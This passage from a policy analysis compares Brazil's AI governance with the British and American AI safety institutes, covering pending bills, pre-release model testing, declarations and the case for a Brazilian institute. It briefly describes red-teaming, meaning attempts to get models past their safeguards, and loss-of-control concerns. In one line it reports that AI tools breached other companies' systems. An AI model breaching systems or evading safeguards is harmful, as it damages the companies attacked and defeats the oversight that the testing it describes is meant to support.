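This policy fills several of the gaps the senators identified, and unlike most of the EBIA, it imposes duties with a deadline. It covers only the CGU, though other agencies could choose to copy it.

### What the pending bills would add

Bill 2338 of 2023 (PL 2338/2023) would bind private companies as well as agencies. According to the Senado Federal, the bill's risk categories run from limited to high, and its safety requirements cover technical reliability, cybersecurity, testing before use and incident handling. Organisations responsible for high-risk systems would have to document how the systems work, record harmful events and provide a way to report failures. They would also need procedures for a person to intervene, including by immediately suspending a system that causes proven or potentially irreversible harm. The bill would also require an algorithmic impact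 assessment for high-risk systems, whereas the EBIA only encouraged such assessments in most cases.

The Senate's text would also require developers of general-purpose and generative AI to make a preliminary assessment of the risks, including "systemic risk". If they found such a risk, they would have to document both their tests for reasonably foreseeable dangers and any dangers they could not remove before putting the system on the market.

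These would be Brazil's first legal duties aimed at something close to frontier models, but the bill defines systemic risk by significant effects on fundamental rights and does not single out weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A regulator could reasonably argue that a model that helps someone cause a massacre threatens the right to life, but a developer could just as easily devote its assessment to discrimination and privacy. A duty to document a danger is also weaker than a duty to keep a model off the market until the danger is under control.

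In 2025 the government sent Congress a separate bill that would allow public support for evaluating the safety of models. This is closer to the work of an AI safety institute than anything in the PBIA except perhaps Action 51. However, the bill would only permit this support, not fund it, and a future government could choose not to provide it.

Neither bill had become law by the latest reports. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, ruled out an immediate vote on PL 2338/2023 because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta also wanted an understanding with the Senate first (Lins 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). This matters in practice because the bill must go back to the Senate if the deputies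 amend it.

By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, but companies still had to meet the electoral court's strict requirements for 2026 (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026). The rules on general-purpose models could therefore still change or be removed before a final vote.

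Narrower bills have made some progress in the meantime. In June 2026 the Chamber's science committee approved a bill on the rights of consumers who use AI, which includes human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The committee also approved PL 6706/25, which would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, as Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reported. Both bills would strengthen protection against rights-based risks, but committee approval does not make either one law.

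## No AI safety institute, and how Brazil differs from the United Kingdom and the United States

None of these bills would create an AI safety institute, a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States both announced one in November 2023. Brazil had none when CEBRI's *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* proposed one in 2025, and it still appears to have none. Brazil's nearest equivalents work mainly on product standards and personal data.

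### What the British and American institutes do

Developers often give an AI safety institute's staff access to a frontier model before its release. The staff try to make the model do something dangerous, such as break into a network or explain how to grow a pathogen. They also look for ways around the safeguards that should make it refuse. The developer can then fix the weaknesses they find before releasing the model.

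The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the science ministry. In 2024 its planned budget was more than £50 million a year until 2030, according to a table that CEBRI reproduced. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October. The new money alone is well over ten times what the PBIA set aside for Action 51, its proposed centre for trustworthy AI.

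The British institute cannot force a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say it relies on developers' goodwill. They still judge it highly effective, because it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and has drawn skilled researchers into government despite lower pay. The number of vulnerabilities comes from the ministry's own annual report and does not show how serious they were or whether the companies fixed them all.

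The American institute has always been smaller. It had $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year and a core team of about 20 people. It too has no regulatory powers. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre still does technical work. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) called it the first from Scale's partnership with the centre. But outsiders now learn much less from CAISSI. In June, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) said the administration had told CAISSI to stop publishing reports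 on leading models. By November it was a "tiny" division with no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026) and PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). The story also said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### What Brazil has instead

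The evidence that Brazil still has no AI safety institute is partly indirect. CEBRI said in 2025 that the country had none. In September 2026, the newspaper O Globo described a debate among Brazilian officials and experts about existential risk and the loss of human control over AI agents. The article, which appears as Grupo de Diarios América's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no 'existencial'*, covers the pending bills and the powers they would give the data protection agency (ANPD), but does not mention a safety institute. It would probably have mentioned a national institute if one existed, though the government could have set up a small unit without much publicity.

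Two other public bodies have or plan AI centres. The first is Inmetro, the federal institute for measurement and product standards, which created its centre through an order of 12 February 2025. The centre's job is to apply AI to measurement and technical regulation and to train specialists, according to Agência Gov's *Inmetro cria seu próprio centro de inteligência artificial aplicada* (2025). This could help Inmetro check whether a device that uses AI gives correct readings, which is very different from testing whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent.

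Unlike the British and American institutes, Inmetro has the power under a 1999 law to write mandatory safety requirements for products sold in Brazil, and its network of inspectors can take samples from the market and start proceedings against suppliers. Nobody seems to have tried to use these powers on a general-purpose AI model, and they may not cover one.

The ANPD is building its own AI centre inside its innovation laboratory. Lobato (2026), in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*, reported that the centre is meant to give the agency the equipment and staff to analyse AI within its existing remit. The department responsible grew from 17 people in April 2026 to 43 by September. The ANPD is examining how companies use personal data to train generative models, and it monitors tools that make sexualised images of people without their consent. It is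 also running a regulatory sandbox with three companies, in medical diagnosis, transport and financial security, to test how well they can explain automated decisions.

Unlike AISI, the ANPD can investigate and punish companies. But its powers concern personal data, and a model could be very good at hacking without misusing anyone's data. The agency has commissioned a study of AI agents, which may bring its work closer to the question of how to keep AI systems under control.

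A second bill in the Chamber of Deputies, PL 2668/2025, would make the ANPD the main AI regulator. The communications committee approved it in August 2026, and three more committees have to consider it before a full vote. The bill would require regular audits of high-risk systems under criteria that the ANPD sets. Companies could use their own specialised staff as auditors, so the audits would not always be independent.

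### The proposal for a Brazilian institute

The 2025 proposal came from the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS Rio), with support from CEBRI, an international relations think tank. The proposed AI Safety and Opportunities Institute (AISO) would do research, develop guidelines, and connect Brazilian bodies with one another and with institutes abroad. It would advise government and companies but have no power to regulate them.

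One of their reasons was that AI specialists are scarce. Most ministries, regulators and companies would not find enough on their own, but a shared institute could serve all of them. They also thought that the first institutes had concentrated too much on safety, and sometimes on existential threats, at the expense of subjects such as bias and competitiveness. A Brazilian institute could therefore study both how to use AI well and how to prevent harm.

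ITS Rio and CEBRI also wanted the institute to be independent, because a body under a single authority can change direction quickly when its leaders do. They pointed to Brazil's internet steering committee, where government shares control with companies, academics and civil society. Events at the American centre since then strengthen this argument. But ITS Rio and CEBRI accepted that independence would make it harder for members of the government to participate formally, and an outside body might struggle to see classified information about threats.

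Microsoft, which sells access to frontier models, paid for part of the work. Companies like it would probably prefer an adviser to a regulator, but there is no evidence that the money changed the recommendations, and government institutes elsewhere also lack regulatory powers. The second half of the institute's name is a better reason for concern, because staff with a duty to promote AI may find it harder to publish a test result that discourages people from using it.

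Some of the people ITS Rio and CEBRI consulted seem to have had a similar worry. In March 2025 the organisers discussed the plan behind closed doors with more than 25 Brazilians, two-thirds of them from government bodies. The summary of the meetings recommends limiting the institute to safety and risk, in the form of "AI red lines" (uses that should be off limits). It also includes suggestions to build on Inmetro and to watch for overlap with Action 51.

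This shows that officials knew of the plan, but there is no public sign that the government has responded to or adopted it. The ANPD's decision to build its own centre suggests that, for now, expertise is growing inside existing agencies.

### When a new frontier model comes out

Suppose an American company finishes a model that is much better than earlier ones at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The company plans to sell it worldwide, including in Brazil.

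In the UK, the company can let AISI test the model before release. AISI's specialists tell the company what they find and can also brief ministers. The public learns what AISI or the company decides to publish. AISI could not stop the company from releasing the model despite a bad result. Ministers could apply pressure in private, as Prime Minister Andy Burnham did in late November 2026 when he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of progress.

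The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the US process, which starts with Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. National security agencies use classified tests to measure a model's skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. If it does, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those companies could then use the model to find and fix their own weak points before attackers had it.

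The tests are voluntary, and outsiders cannot check them. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the official had given no details of the measures or of how agencies would report results. The White House still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director both writes the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. Secrecy has a real justification, since a detailed report on what a model can break into would help attackers. That justification is weaker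 for the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which are also unpublished.

In Brazil, no public body is responsible for testing the model before release, and the company has no legal duty to tell the government about it beforehand. Officials would learn about it from the company's announcement and anything AISI had published. University researchers could then buy access and test it. The ANPD could investigate how the company had used Brazilians' data, but the data protection law does not clearly let it restrict a model because of its hacking ability. A Brazilian bank would get no head start in preparing for attacks unless it managed to qualify as a trusted partner.

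The UK and US testing bodies could not keep the model off the market either, but they would know about the danger sooner than Brazil would and could warn the people who run hospitals and power grids.

PL 2338/2023 would narrow the gap a little by requiring developers to document their own tests for systemic risk before release. Brazilian authorities would still need staff who could judge whether those tests were thorough.

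### What the three governments signed

Brazil has had a mixed record since endorsing the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments recognised that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

| Text or group | Brazil | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
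| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched November 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | Yes | No | No |

Brazil's absence from the Seoul Declaration is weak evidence of its views, because only ten countries and the European Union signed. Its absence from the ministerial statement is slightly stronger evidence, because that statement dealt directly with severe risks from frontier models and had the support of 27 countries, including Chile, Mexico, Kenya and India.

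The lack of an institute does not fully explain why Brazil is outside the network. Kenya and Australia were among its first members, though neither had an institute in October 2024, according to the table CEBRI reproduced. Brazil could probably have asked to join without one too.

The Paris statement gave more weight to access, sustainability and work, which are closer to the PBIA's themes. By then the British and American governments were also moving away from the language used at Bletchley.

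### How London and Washington have changed

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Technology secretary Peter Kyle emphasized criminal and hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, but CEBRI noted that the institute's mandate and structure stayed largely the same. The government has also made competitiveness part of its message. When the finance ministry announced the £120 million for AISI, it promised £60 million more for a fund that invests in British AI companies. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the country could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas", a view consistent with the PBIA.

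Loss of control then became a top concern again. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Burnham on 29 November about the growing risks. He read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute believed, though with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

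Burnham responded with four principles: people must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public good. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on them during the UK's 2027 presidency (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). These plans do not yet put any new duty on developers.

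In the United States, by contrast, President Donald Trump repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI risks in January 2025, and at the Paris summit the American delegation argued for less government oversight. His administration partly returned to the subject with the 2026 tests, which Trump ordered in June. His team settled the details in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. But the tests measure hacking ability, and the order treats frontier AI mainly as a matter of national security.

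Brazil's government talks about AI risk mostly in terms of rights. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Lula listed autonomous weapons, hate speech, disinformation, sexual images of women and children, and worsening conditions at work, according to Agência Gov's *No G7, Lula volta a defender regulação do ambiente digital* (2026). Autonomous weapons could cause harm on a very large scale, but every danger in the report of the speech comes from people using AI badly. Lula seems not to have mentioned the risk of an AI system escaping its operators' control.

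### Immediate and existential risks

There is a good case for Brazil's priorities. No Brazilian company trains frontier models, so the government has little influence over how developers build them. A Brazilian institute would have to ask foreign companies for early access to their models, and they might see little reason to agree. Meanwhile, Brazilians are already being harmed. Lula cited a UNICEF finding that one in five Brazilians aged 12 to 17 had suffered sexual exploitation or abuse online. The figure is not limited to cases involving AI, but image generators plainly make this kind of abuse easier. When specialists are scarce, a government can reasonably assign them to harms that are already occurring.

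Brazil could also rely on others to do the testing. If AISI finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, Brazilian users benefit without Brazil paying for the tests.

But Brazil uses these models and shares their risks. Burnham told the committee that British organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. An attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that month also appeared to involve AI tools. Better reporting could explain some of the rise, and officials had not finished investigating the ministry attack. Still, attackers can use the same tools against Brazil, where the federal government is putting AI into more of its services.

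Brazil can also rely on other countries' tests only if those countries share the results. The American results are classified, and AISI depends on companies that can withdraw their cooperation. Neither has a particular reason to check whether a model's safeguards work as well in Portuguese as in English, or how a model would perform against the software Brazilian banks use.

Access is easier to get than it looks, because anyone can download some of the most capable models. The AI Security Institute found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A criminal in Brazil can run such a model on rented computers, and no company can cut off access. Brazilian researchers can also test it without asking permission.

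An institute also would not have to be as large as Britain's. Singapore's is attached to a university and has a budget of about US$7.5 million a year. That is several times the yearly budget planned for Action 51, but small compared with the Brazilian government's August 2026 package. Much of the work would address both kinds of risk, since someone who can test whether a model gives instructions for making a weapon can also test whether it produces sexual images of children.

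Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and Brazil, as a member of the G20, will take part in the talks on the Manchester Compact. Brazil could ask for joint tests in Portuguese, or for early warning of models with unusual cyber abilities. For either, Brazil would need at least a small team with the skills to use the results, and a clear decision about which ministry or agency that team would work for.
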